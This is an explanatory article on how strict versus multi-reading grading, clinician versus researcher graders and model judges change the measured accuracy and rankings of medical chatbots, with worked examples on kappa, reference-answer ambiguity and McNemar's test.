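# How strict and clinician grading change the measured accuracy of medical chatbots

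## What does it mean to grade a medical chatbot's answer as correct?

A medical chatbot is a program that answers health questions in ordinary language. Most run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text and write an answer piece by piece. Patients ask them about symptoms and medicines, and doctors use them to search patients' records. The usual measure of how good a chatbot is is accuracy, the percentage of test questions it answers correctly.

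To measure a chatbot's accuracy, researchers collect questions and record a reference answer for each one before grading starts. The chatbot answers the questions, and a grader compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The chatbot's accuracy is the average of these marks, and a ranking lists chatbots in order of accuracy.

Small differences in marking matter because models' final scores are often very close. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 exam-style questions. On the 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing examination, the four best models scored between 93.95% and 94.66%, a spread of about nine questions. Those questions were multiple choice, so graders had no discretion. With free-text answers, nine marks can easily depend on how the grader treats a few unexpected but reasonable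 replies.

### When a key decides and when a person must judge

In a multiple-choice test, the chatbot picks a letter and a program checks it against the answer key. All the judgement goes into writing the question and the key, so marking is easy and repeatable, but the key can still be wrong. One of Nananukul and Kejriwal's questions asks whether the Barthel index, a score of how well a patient manages daily activities, is on its own an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The key is "yes". All twelve models answered "no" and were marked wrong.

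To grade a free-text answer, a grader must decide whether it means the same thing as the answer key, even if the wording differs. This is sometimes easy, as when the key was "CRISPR", a gene-editing tool, and the grader accepted "CRISPR-Cas9". In a harder case, the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA, but the model named DNA damage in general. The grader accepted that too, but an outside expert who reviewed the mark called it borderline. The model's statement was true, but it was unclear how much detail the question required.

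The grader in both cases was a model judge, a language model that marks the answers of other models. Nananukul and Kejriwal used one because they had removed the answer options from 2,576 of their questions and needed to mark tens of thousands of free-text replies. Average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal attribute much of the fall to the models no longer being able to eliminate implausible options or recognise the right one.

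That explanation is probably right for a large part of the drop, but removing the options also changes the question. The four options show what kind of answer the examiner wants, such as a disease rather than its cause, or a drug rather than a class of drugs. Without them, a model has to guess, and a true statement of the wrong kind counts as an error. To check their judge, Nananukul and Kejriwal had a veterinarian with training in clinical reasoning review 50 of its marks. The veterinarian agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections, but could see the answer key, so the check mainly shows that the judge compared answers with the key accurately. It can't show how many of the rejected answers a doctor would have accepted without the key.

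Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, found a similar fall across seven models on 1,035 diagnostic cases, from 76.9% with options to 57.0% without. They marked the free-text diagnoses differently. When automatic scoring could not settle a reply, a model judge was given the reply and the original options, but not the key, and picked the option that best described the diagnosis. The researchers then compared that option with the key. This procedure allows for synonyms and prevents the expected answer from biasing the judge. It also limits correct answers to the exam's list, and a reply that the judge could not match to any option counted as wrong.

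*Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), written at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes human experts as both establishing the reference standard and evaluating a model's output. An expert who writes the reference answer decides in advance what the question means, but one who grades a reply can still notice that the question had another meaning.

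### One question, four answers

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot with access to a patient's records, "What did the patient's last heart ultrasound show?" In this invented case, the record holds two scans. A complete scan in January found normal pumping function and healthy valves. A shorter scan in May found a moderately leaking mitral valve and an ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart's main chamber pushes out with each beat) of 40%, which is lower than normal. The researchers who built the test used the pumping function from the May scan as the reference answer.

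The doctor's question has more than one reasonable interpretation, or reading. "Show" could refer to the pumping function or to the valves, and "last heart ultrasound" could mean the most recent scan of any kind or the most recent complete one. All of these readings are valid. Under strict grading, an answer counts as correct only if it agrees with the single reference answer, while multi-reading grading accepts a correct answer to any valid reading.

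| Chatbot's answer | Strict grading | Multi-reading grading |
|---|---|---|
| The May scan showed an ejection fraction of 40%. | Correct | Correct |
| The May scan showed a moderately leaking mitral valve. | Wrong | Correct |
| The last complete scan, in January, showed normal pumping function. | Wrong | Correct |
| The May scan showed a blood clot in the heart. | Wrong | Wrong |

Strict grading credits one of the four answers, and multi-reading grading credits three. The valve and January answers are valid alternatives, meaning that they don't match the reference answer but are correct under another valid reading. Both methods reject the clot answer as an error of fact, because neither scan showed a clot. Marking it correct would be false credit, which means crediting an answer that is wrong under every valid reading.

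*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from the notes of Stanford patients and describes how readings of a question can differ in time frame, clinical focus or level of detail. Some of the ambiguity comes from how the questions were written. A language model drafted a precise question with a matching answer, then rephrased the question as a doctor would put it, because the drafts were more specific than the questions clinicians normally ask. The reference answer stayed attached to the shorter, looser question, so a chatbot given only that version has no information about which precise question the answer belongs to. How often this happens, and how much it changes scores, would need to be measured. If one model gives more valid alternative answers than another, the choice of grading rule can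 change which of them ranks higher.

Either a researcher or a clinician can apply strict or multi-reading grading. A researcher grader is a member of the study team who marks from the reference answer and need not have clinical training. A clinician grader is a practising health professional who marks from clinical judgement, with or without a reference answer. A researcher with a list of accepted readings can apply multi-reading grading, and a clinician told to match the reference answer will grade strictly. Clinical judgement can also be the harsher standard. A cardiologist might reject the January answer because the patient's heart has weakened since then, and might fault the reference answer for leaving out the leaking valve.

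### Who grades in practice

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Yang, Ko and Woo (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, August 2026), is the best overview of human grading. It reviews 71 studies in which people judged the health-related output of language models. Twenty-six concerned clinical work, such as support for diagnosis and treatment decisions, and 45 concerned public health, which in the review includes answering patients' questions and patient education.

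Clinicians did most of the grading. In 51 of the 71 studies, all the graders were clinicians from a single specialty, and in another five they were clinicians from several specialties. Nine panels mixed clinicians with other people, such as patients or students, and three had no clinicians. The other three studies did not report enough to classify. Most panels were small, with one or two graders in 22 studies and three to five in 25, so one grader's habits can change the result. Graders from the same specialty may also interpret a question the same way. Three cardiologists might all take the heart-ultrasound question to be about pumping function, and their agreement would hide the other possible readings.

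Studies also differed in what they meant by a good answer. Yang and colleagues sorted the criteria into accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. Accuracy included freedom from factual error (45 studies) and agreement with clinical guidelines or the medical literature (12 studies). Only 17 studies assessed whether an answer directly addresses the intent of the question, which is the criterion closest to the problem of readings. "Usefulness" meant relevance in one study and completeness or clarity in others, and five studies did not define their criteria.

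Most graders had more options than correct or wrong. The most common format was a five-point rating scale, which 24 studies used. In 23 studies, the researchers wrote their own scoring guide, and only two studies relied on a validated instrument alone. To turn ratings into an accuracy percentage, somebody has to choose the lowest rating that counts as correct, which is another decision about strictness. If the valve answer receives 3 out of 5 for being true but incomplete, it counts as correct with a cut-off of 3 but wrong with a cut-off of 4.

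The 71 studies reported the subjectivity of their graders more often than any other limitation. Clinical studies also often reported having too few graders, while public health studies reported narrow panels and a lack of standard measures. In some studies, graders interpreted the same criterion differently or struggled to distinguish neighbouring points on a scale. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, a review of health care communication, also found that expert evaluation was the main method and that validated tools were rare.

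The JMIR review covers studies published up to July 2025, and 70 of the 71 tested a version of ChatGPT, so it describes how people graded an earlier generation of models. Yang and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, which is normal for a scoping review. More importantly for rankings, they excluded studies whose main purpose was to select or optimise a model. Their finding that clinicians did most of the grading may therefore not hold for the large benchmark comparisons that produce rankings. In those, a model often grades the answers and people check a small sample, as the veterinarian did for Nananukul and Kejriwal.

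### How to measure agreement between graders

When two people grade the same answers, the simplest comparison is the percentage on which they give the same mark. That number can flatter them. If both graders mark most answers correct, they will agree often even if neither reads the answers with any care. Kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

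A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In an invented example, a researcher and a clinician each grade the same 100 answers.

| | Clinician: correct | Clinician: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher: correct | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Researcher: wrong | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The chatbot's accuracy is 65% according to the researcher and 80% according to the clinician. They gave the same mark to 60 + 15 = 75 answers, so observed agreement is 0.75. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each marked answers at random but kept the same overall rates. Both would say "correct" with probability 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52 and "wrong" with probability 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07, for a total of 0.59. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.16 / 0.41, or about 0.39.

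Richard Landis and Gary Koch's widely used 1977 scale classes values from 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair" agreement. McHugh (2012), in a guide to the statistic for health researchers, considers that scale too lenient and treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. The estimate is also imprecise. McHugh's method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.60 for these 100 answers, which ranges from slight to nearly substantial agreement on the Landis and Koch scale.

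McHugh treats disagreement between two raters as error, on the grounds that only one of them can be right. That reasoning works for a laboratory slide, which either contains abnormal cells or does not, but it works less well for grading a chatbot's answers. If the researcher marks the valve answer wrong because it doesn't match the reference answer, and the clinician marks it correct because the May scan did show a leaking valve, both have applied their own rules correctly. A low kappa between them may result from careless grading or from different rules, and kappa alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

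Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the disagreement, so a study that reports only kappa leaves out information about how the choice of grader affects the score. In the example, the clinician alone accepted 20 answers and the researcher alone accepted 5, so their accuracy figures differ by 15 points. If the 25 disputed answers had split 13 to 12, kappa would have been almost the same, about 0.37, but the accuracy figures would have differed by a single point.

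Comparing kappas across studies also requires looking at the task. In the study by Fang and colleagues, two resident physicians independently matched 70 free-text diagnoses to the exam options. They agreed on 84.6% of items, with a kappa of 0.75, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.38. This is lower than in the invented example because the physicians chose among several options, not just between correct and wrong. With a chance agreement of 0.59, the same 84.6% would give a kappa of only 0.62. McHugh advises reporting both kappa and the raw percentage.

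Cahoon and colleagues found that agreement between graders varied widely within one project. Two annotators checked whether individual facts in the reference answers also appeared in the chatbots' answers, and reached a kappa of 0.61. When they checked whether facts in the chatbots' answers appeared in the reference answers, kappa was 0.78. Two physicians then compared 50 pairs of whole answers. Their kappa was 0.71 on which answer was more concise, 0.37 on which was more complete, and 0.29 on which was more relevant, though the exact values are uncertain because the sample is small. Agreement on relevance may have been lowest because physicians who interpret a question differently are likely to disagree about which answer is more relevant to it.

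## How often do medical questions have several valid answers, and how far do scores move when all are credited?

How often a medical question has several valid answers depends mostly on the kind of question. Physicians who rechecked licensing-exam questions agreed that about 0.7% had more than one correct answer. Other physicians reviewed 100 questions of the kind doctors ask a records chatbot, and accepted at least one additional interpretation for 87 of them. Scores rise if a chatbot gets credit for its best match, but can fall if researchers average over everything the experts thought possible.

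### Why a sensible answer can miss the key

An underspecified question, such as the one about the heart ultrasound, leaves out information needed to answer it. One follow-up question to the doctor would supply the missing detail.

Clinicians can also disagree about a clear question. To diagnose some blood diseases, a pathologist sorts bone marrow cells into types under a microscope. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites studies in which trained readers differed enough to change the diagnosis in a fair number of cases. The patient normally has one disease, so the readers can't all be right, but nobody can say for certain who is wrong. Some researchers now keep such disagreements in their data. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI advice on lung cancer treatment, two oncologists independently labelled 50 cases as supported, partially supported, unsupported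 or lacking information. The researchers did not require a joint label. They had deliberately picked many hard cases, including 30 on which AI systems had disagreed, so the oncologists probably differed more often than they would in ordinary practice.

Sometimes a medical question has several treatments that no doctor would dispute. Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) collected medical questions with reference answers in *MORQA*. One is from a person who rinses out ear wax with peroxide and wants to know if this is harmful. The reference answer suggests softening the wax with mineral oil, baby oil, glycerin or commercial drops. If it named only glycerin, a strict grader would have to reject baby oil. One remedy is to collect more reference answers. Yim and colleagues have 926 for their 100 test questions about skin problems.

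Finally, the answer key may be wrong, or guidelines may have changed since it was written. The researchers should then correct the key and mark the answer again, rather than make an allowance for ambiguity.

These causes are harder to separate in real data than to define. Two physicians reviewed each question and reference answer in the Stanford benchmark by Cahoon and colleagues. The researchers kept a question if at least one of the two found nothing missing, irrelevant or invented in the answer, which left 508 questions. Requiring both physicians to approve would have left only 308, so one of the two reviewers found fault with about 39% of the reference answers in the final benchmark. Cahoon and colleagues read 50 of the disagreements and concluded that most came from preferences about the level of detail and were unlikely to affect care. Much of this apparent disagreement among clinicians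 probably comes from questions that don't say how much detail the doctor wants.

### The Stanford experiment with several readings

The Benchmark for Retrieving Information in EHRs (electronic health records), or BRIE, appeared in September 2026. Its 508 questions cover things a doctor might look up when admitting a patient to hospital. The records contain a median of 400 notes per patient. Cahoon and colleagues tested nine models, each with four or five ways of supplying the notes, for a total of 38 configurations.

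They did not mark whole answers as correct or wrong. A model split each reference answer and each chatbot reply into single facts, and a model judge checked which facts the two had in common. This gives two scores:

fact recall = reference facts that the reply supports / all reference facts

fact precision = reply facts that the reference answer supports / all reply facts

Low recall means the reply left out things that are in the reference answer, while low precision means it included things that are not, whether or not they are true.

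The heart-ultrasound case shows that both scores depend on how the question is read. Suppose a chatbot replies with three facts: the patient had a scan in May, it showed a moderately leaking mitral valve, and the valves had been healthy in January. One reference answer covers the pumping function and another covers the valves. Each contains two facts, that the patient had a scan in May and what the scan found.

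| Reference answer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Scan in May; ejection fraction of 40% | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Scan in May; moderately leaking mitral valve | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

Multi-reference scoring compares an answer with several reference answers and keeps the best score. In this invented case, it would raise the recall of the same reply from 0.50 to 1.00.

To try this on real answers, Cahoon and colleagues sampled 100 of the 508 questions. For each one, a language model generated eight to ten readings. It then looked up the relevant facts in the patient's record and wrote a precise question and answer for each reading. To get more variety, the researchers prompted the model to write from the viewpoint of a particular professional, such as an emergency doctor, a pharmacist or a social worker. The model then removed near-duplicates and implausible readings, leaving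 two to five for each original question.

Four board-certified physicians checked the results. They accepted a reading if it reasonably narrowed the original question and its answer also correctly answered the original. They could edit the text but rarely needed to. They judged 96.5% of the answers accurate and 91.6% complete. Eighty-seven of the 100 questions had at least one further valid reading. The average was 3.18, with a range of one to five.

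The 87% figure measures how often a determined search turns up a reading that a physician will accept. Two doctors who typed the same question would probably want different things less often than that. Level of detail also counted as a difference between readings, and almost any question about a patient's history can be answered briefly or thoroughly.

The researchers then rescored the chatbots' existing replies against all the approved reference answers and kept the highest scores. Average recall rose by 0.12 and average precision by 0.14. Cahoon and colleagues also report these as relative gains of 31.4% and 45.4%, but the absolute figures are easier to interpret. A 31.4% gain of 0.12 would imply a starting recall of about 0.38, whereas recall averaged about 0.69 across the 38 configurations on the full benchmark. The sampled questions may have been harder, or the percentages may be averages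 over individual replies, which would be strongly affected by replies with very low starting scores.

In 37 of the 38 configurations, another reading gave higher recall on 37 to 50 of the 87 questions. Gains in precision varied more. When the models received the most recent notes, Claude Opus 4.7 gained precision on 67 questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 41. Claude's replies tended to be longer, so they contained more material that one reference answer might lack but another might include. Most of that material was true. In a separate check on 50 questions, the researchers found support in the patient's record for 99.2% of the facts they tested.

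### How much the BRIE ranking changed

Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at the top of the ranking and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite at the bottom. The configurations in between moved more. One configuration of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, rose from 10th to 4th on recall. In it, the model received only the newest notes, up to 180,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The scores in the middle of the table were very close, so a small difference in score could move a system six places. On all 508 questions, this Kimi configuration had a recall of 0.742 and came 14th, while the configuration in 4th place had 0.764. Kimi's confidence interval ran from 0.706 to 0.778, which includes the scores of every configuration from 3rd place to 20th. The comparison of readings used far fewer questions, so its ranks are even less certain. That comparison is good evidence that the scoring rule can reorder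 closely matched systems, but weak evidence that Kimi is particularly good at finding alternative readings.

Keeping the best score also gives an upper bound, because the doctor who asked the question had a particular reading in mind, and a reply that fits another valid reading may be useless to that doctor. Adding reference answers also tends to raise the maximum by chance alone. Suppose a reply's recall against any one reference answer is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, independently of the others. The expected score is 0.70 with one reference answer and about 0.88 with four, because the chance that all four come out low is only one in sixteen. The true score could also be lower than the original one, since the doctor may have meant another reading that the reply might have served even worse.

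Averaging over the readings would avoid the automatic rise, but it would lower the score of a reply that answers one reading well and ignores the rest. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either method. Yim and colleagues tried both the highest score and the average when using automatic measures of text similarity to compare replies with several references. On their English questions, the two methods' correlations with human ratings differed by at most 0.07, and neither was consistently better.

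In the BRIE experiment, the same model judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, checked the facts under both scoring rules. The four physicians approved the reference answers but did not grade the replies. The result is easier to interpret because only the set of accepted answers changed, but it can't show how clinicians' and researchers' grades would differ on the same replies.

### When the experts disagree about the diagnosis

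Several years before BRIE, *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) examined a related problem in dermatology. It studied image classifiers, not chatbots, that looked at photographs and chose from a list of 419 skin conditions. Several dermatologists had reviewed each case, and each had given a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

The usual practice was to reduce these lists to one label. A condition scored 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, and the condition with the highest total counted as the correct answer. The other conditions received no credit, even when their totals were close to the highest.

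In one case, six dermatologists ranked possible diagnoses for the same lesion from pictures. Three ranked haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, first or joint first, and two did the same with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Two classifiers each produced three possible diagnoses. Both included haemangioma, but only classifier B included melanoma. If haemangioma is the official label, both classifiers get full marks, even though classifier A left out melanoma, which five of the six dermatologists had listed.

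Stutz and colleagues replaced the single label with a range of possible ones. They used a statistical model to estimate, from the dermatologists' lists, how plausible each condition is and how uncertain that estimate is. They then drew 1,000 samples from the model, took the most plausible condition in each as the correct answer, and averaged a classifier's score across the samples. In the melanoma case, classifier B's three diagnoses included the correct answer in every sample, and classifier A's included it in 70%. With a different statistical model, the figures were 99% for B and 52% for A.

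In at least a quarter of the cases, the dermatologists' lists left real doubt about which condition should rank first. A classifier's accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on the sample. Scoring against a single label typically overstated performance. A stricter measure required the classifier's top two or three conditions to match exactly the two or three most plausible conditions according to the experts' lists. Under this measure, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four classifiers changed.

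Using a single reference answer made models look worse in BRIE but better in dermatology, because the researchers treated the extra answers differently. Cahoon and colleagues scored each reply against the reference answer it matched best. Stutz and colleagues considered all the plausible diagnoses and penalized a classifier for missing them. Their approach suits diagnosis, where the patient usually has one condition and doctors don't know which. It would suit the heart-ultrasound question less well, since the valve finding and the pumping finding are both true.

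Stutz and colleagues also separate two sources of doubt. Annotation uncertainty comes from having experts who are too few, unreliable or given unclear instructions, and more or better opinions can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty remains however many experts look, for example because a photograph doesn't contain enough information to tell two conditions apart. If a thousand dermatologists split evenly between two diagnoses, very little annotation uncertainty is left, but the case is still ambiguous.

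One difficulty with this approach is deciding how far to trust the experts, since a careless dermatologist's odd suggestion could make a clear case look uncertain. The statistical models have a setting for this, and it strongly affected the scores. Stutz and colleagues did not know the right value, so they reported results over a range. Using a single label means trusting the combined opinion completely, which is also an assumption, though a less visible one.

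In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye and colleagues (2024) sorted cases by how far three dermatologists agreed on them. They report complete disagreement in 40.7% of clinic cases and 35.3% of patient-submitted cases, although the patient numbers in the same table suggest smaller shares. On clinic cases where the panel was unanimous, dermatologists had the right condition among their first three guesses 91.5% of the time, and the AI system 81.6%. Where the panel disagreed completely, the figures were 61.6% for dermatologists and 63.0% for the AI. The dermatologists' ten-point lead disappeared in the cases where the correct answer was most doubtful, so a comparison between doctors and AI can depend on how many such cases a test includes.

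Later papers extend the argument beyond skin conditions. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) recommends scoring directly against the share of experts who chose each label. If two of five experts see a disease, the case counts as 0.4 instead of a plain "no". The calculations are about as quick as the ordinary ones, but researchers need to keep and publish the individual opinions. The paper also notes that examining tissue under a microscope, which dermatologists treat as the gold standard, produces only moderate agreement. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* concludes more generally that a system scoring 94% against experts' labels has agreed with those labels 94% of the time, which is different from being right about 94% of patients.

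### Rechecking a licensing exam

In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab and colleagues at Google (2024) applied some of these ideas to MedQA, a standard test for medical language models. Its test set has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. At least three US physicians answered each question, assessed the official answer and reported any missing information. The researchers then repeatedly drew committees of three from the physicians' responses and counted how often the members agreed that a question was faulty.

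When a unanimous vote was required, 3.8% of questions lacked necessary information, such as a figure or a laboratory result. Another 2.9% probably had a wrong answer key, and 0.7% were ambiguous, with more than one correct option. On this exam, probable wrong keys were about four times as common as questions with several right answers.

Removing the questions that physicians unanimously judged faulty, about 7% of the total, raised the accuracy of Google's Med-Gemini model from 91.1% to 91.8%. When the researchers instead removed those that a majority judged faulty, they discarded up to 20.9% of the questions, and accuracy reached 92.9%. The difference in the number discarded shows that physicians often disagreed about whether a question was faulty.

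The 0.7-point gain came from removing only a few questions. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that Med-Gemini missed nearly a fifth of the questions removed under the unanimous rule, compared with about 8% of the rest. Some of the answers marked wrong were therefore probably not errors. The gain is also similar in size to Med-Gemini's lead over the previous record, set by a GPT-4 system. Med-Gemini scored 91.1%, 0.9 points higher, when both were graded with the original key.

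Errors in the answer key matter more as scores approach 100%. If the key is wrong on 2.9% of the 1,273 questions, or about 37, a doctor who answered every question correctly would score about 97%. The four best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's 2026 comparison were about nine questions apart on a licensing test of the same size, a difference that errors in the key could easily produce.

Saab and colleagues removed doubtful questions rather than crediting alternative answers. Removal is simpler because nobody has to decide which other answers deserve a mark. But it also makes the test easier and less like medical practice, where doctors can't skip ambiguous cases. If a model is good at handling ambiguity, removing those questions hides its advantage.

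The share of questions with several valid answers is 0.7% here and 87% in BRIE, partly because exam writers try to leave only one defensible option, while BRIE's questions imitate the way busy doctors talk. Questions also counted toward the 0.7% only if a committee agreed unanimously, whereas in BRIE a model searched for alternatives and physicians only had to approve them. If both had used the same procedure, the gap would probably be smaller but still large.

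### Other kinds of strictness

Two recent studies compared lenient and strict marking without changing which answers counted as valid. In *Performance of large language models on sleep medicine certification examination*, Koç, Ataş and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 197 multiple-choice questions three times each, in a new chat every time. A model earned the mark under the lenient rule if at least one of its three answers was correct, and under the strict rule only if all three were correct.

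Mean accuracy was 91.1% with the lenient rule and 86.9% with the strict one. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two rules was 0.879, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the top three models and the bottom one kept their places. The clearest exception was GPT-3.5, an old model, which fell from 4th to 7th. On 22 of the 197 questions, it had given the right answer only once in three attempts.

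The strict rule in this study rewards consistency. Each question had only one correct option, so the result doesn't show how a ranking would change under alternative readings. The lenient rule does share a weakness with keeping the best of several reference scores, because more chances raise the score in both cases. A model guessing at random among five options would get at least one of three attempts right 49% of the time, and all three right less than 1% of the time.

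The two sleep specialists who wrote the study's questions first chose the correct options independently, with a kappa of 0.91. With five options and a chance agreement of about 0.2, that implies they chose differently on roughly 7% of the questions, or about 14 of them. They resolved these disagreements before testing the models. Most researchers would call this kappa excellent, but it can still leave more disputed questions than the difference between two leading models. In this test, the second and third models were one question apart.

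The other study varied the credit for incomplete answers. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases and collected 16,254 responses. The questions followed each case from possible diagnoses through tests to the final diagnosis and treatment. According to a summary by the health website Peter Attia MD, medical students marked the responses against answer keys from the MSD Manual, a medical reference.

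According to the summary, the models averaged about 75% with partial credit on questions that asked for a list of possible diagnoses. When a response counted as a failure unless it was completely correct, all 21 models failed more than 80% of the time on the same questions. On final diagnosis, accuracy was roughly 85% to 95%, and failure rates stayed below 40%.

An accuracy of 75% and a failure rate above 80% can both describe the same answers. Suppose a complete answer has six parts, and a model gets each part right with a probability of 0.75, independently of the others. It averages 75% with partial credit, but gets all six parts right on only 0.75⁶ = 18% of questions, so it fails the other 82%. All-or-nothing marking becomes harsher as the expected list gets longer. Much of the contrast between listing diagnoses and naming the final one may therefore reflect the number of items in the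 answer key, although Rao and colleagues found that listing possible diagnoses was one of the models' most consistent weaknesses with partial credit too.

Rao and colleagues also combined the five parts of the test into a new score, PrIME-LLM, to penalise models that are strong in some parts and weak in others. They plotted a model's accuracy in each part along one of five axes, joined the points, and measured the area of the resulting shape as a share of the largest possible area. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, while PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 64% to 78%.

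Some of that wider range arises because the score multiplies accuracies together, which widens the gaps between models even when none of them has a weak spot. If the axes are evenly spaced and a, b, c, d and e are the accuracies in order around the plot, the score is (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5. A model with 80% accuracy in every part would score 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and one with 88% would score 77%, so an 8-point gap in accuracy becomes a 13-point gap in score.

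Neither partial credit nor the new score would give full marks to a model that interpreted the question differently from the answer key. Suppose a doctor asks what could be causing a patient's chest pain. A model names the three most likely causes, but the answer key lists six. The model scores zero under all-or-nothing marking and half under partial credit. If the doctor wanted only the most likely causes, the model's answer was complete, but only a grader who accepts that reading would give it full marks.

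## How can crediting other readings reverse the order of two models?

Crediting other readings raises the score of any model that gives valid alternatives. Two models swap places only if the lower-scoring one gains enough marks to overtake the other.

### The condition for a reversal

Let r be the share of a model's answers that match the reference answer. A lenient grader also credits some answers that don't match. Let v be the share of all answers credited as valid alternatives, and f the share credited despite being wrong.

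strict score = r

lenient score = r + v + f

Suppose model A leads model B under strict grading. B overtakes A under lenient grading if r + v + f is higher for B than for A. Rearranged, the condition is:

(v + f for B) − (v + f for A) > (r for A) − (r for B)

In words, B's extra gain must be larger than A's strict lead. Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
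|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference answer | 70 | 62 | A leads by 8 |
| Gains from lenient grading | 5 | 20 | B gains 15 more |
| Lenient score | 75 | 82 | B leads by 7 |

The formula assumes that the lenient grader accepts every answer that matches the reference. A clinician who thinks a reference answer is wrong or incomplete may reject some answers that match it. If w is the share of answers rejected this way, the new score is r − w + v + f. Model A could then lose its lead even if neither model gained any marks.

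Models can differ in how often they give a right answer that a strict rule rejects. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, reports that some models picked the correct option on multiple-choice questions but lost the mark because they wrote it in the wrong format. Smaller models and those with extra medical training did this more often. The researchers changed the grading program to accept the letter, the text of the option, or both. A strict rule can also take more marks from one model than from another when a question is ambiguous, and ambiguity is harder to fix than format.

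### Why equal leniency keeps the order

Now suppose a grader credits every non-matching answer with the same probability q, whichever model wrote it. A model's expected score is then:

r + q(1 − r) = q + (1 − q)r

If q is less than 1, this score still rises with r, so the model with more matching answers stays ahead, but its lead shrinks to (1 − q) times its original size. With q = 0.4, A's score rises from 70% to 82% and B's from 62% to 77.2%, so A's lead falls from 8 points to 4.8.

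B gains more than A here, 15.2 points against 12, because it had more non-matching answers. A larger gain for the weaker model therefore doesn't by itself show that the grader treats the two differently. The share of non-matching answers credited for each model is a better comparison. In the 100-question example, the grader credited 5 of A's 30 non-matching answers (17%) and 20 of B's 38 (53%). B needed more than 13 of its 38, or about 34%, to overtake A.

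The proof applies only to expected scores, so luck can still reverse the order on a short test. If the grader credited each non-matching answer independently with probability q = 0.4, B would overtake A on these 100 questions about one time in ten.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version that includes graders who reject correct answers. If a grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the expected score is 0.6 times the true accuracy, plus 0.3. The expected score rises with true accuracy whenever the two error rates add up to less than 1, so the better model still has the higher expected score as long as the error rates are the same for both models.

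Real graders don't always meet that condition. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared two model judges on 11 models. The stricter judge gave every model fewer positive marks, but the reduction varied enough between models that some changed rank.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a larger distortion on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 71.8%, so Gemma led by 4.8 points. Two language models acting as judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. Gemma trailed Qwen by 12.7 points under one judge and 11.5 under the other.

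The main reason was that the judge with the larger error was stricter with Gemma, accepting only 75% of its correct answers compared with about 99% of Qwen's. Some of the rejections may have been fair, since a model can pick the right letter after poor reasoning. Fiedler also tried a standard statistical correction that applied the error rates measured on Qwen to both models. This made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind.

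### Testing whether a lead is more than luck

In the 100-question example, A's strict lead and B's lenient lead might both be accidents of which questions the researchers chose. Because both models answered the same questions, the researchers can check this with McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It starts by sorting the questions according to which models got them right. Under strict grading, the invented results are:

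| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 50 | 20 |
| A wrong | 12 | 18 |

Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't show which is better. That leaves 32 questions that only one model got right. If the models were equally good, each of these would be as likely to favour A as B, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12, in either direction, would be about 0.22. Researchers usually look for a probability below 0.05 (this is called the p-value), so this lead could easily be luck.

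Suppose that lenient grading gives B marks on 13 of the questions that only A had right and on 7 that both had missed. It also gives A marks on 3 questions that only B had right and on 2 others that both had missed. Only A is now correct on 20 − 13 + 2 = 9 questions, and only B on 12 − 3 + 7 = 16. The p-value for 9 against 16 is about 0.23, so B's new lead could easily be due to chance too.

The same test can compare the models' gains. In this example, the two models never gain a mark on the same question, so there are 25 questions on which only one model gains.

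| What the test compares | A only | B only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under strict grading | 20 | 12 | 0.22 |
| Correct under lenient grading | 9 | 16 | 0.23 |
| Gained a mark from lenient grading | 5 | 20 | 0.004 |

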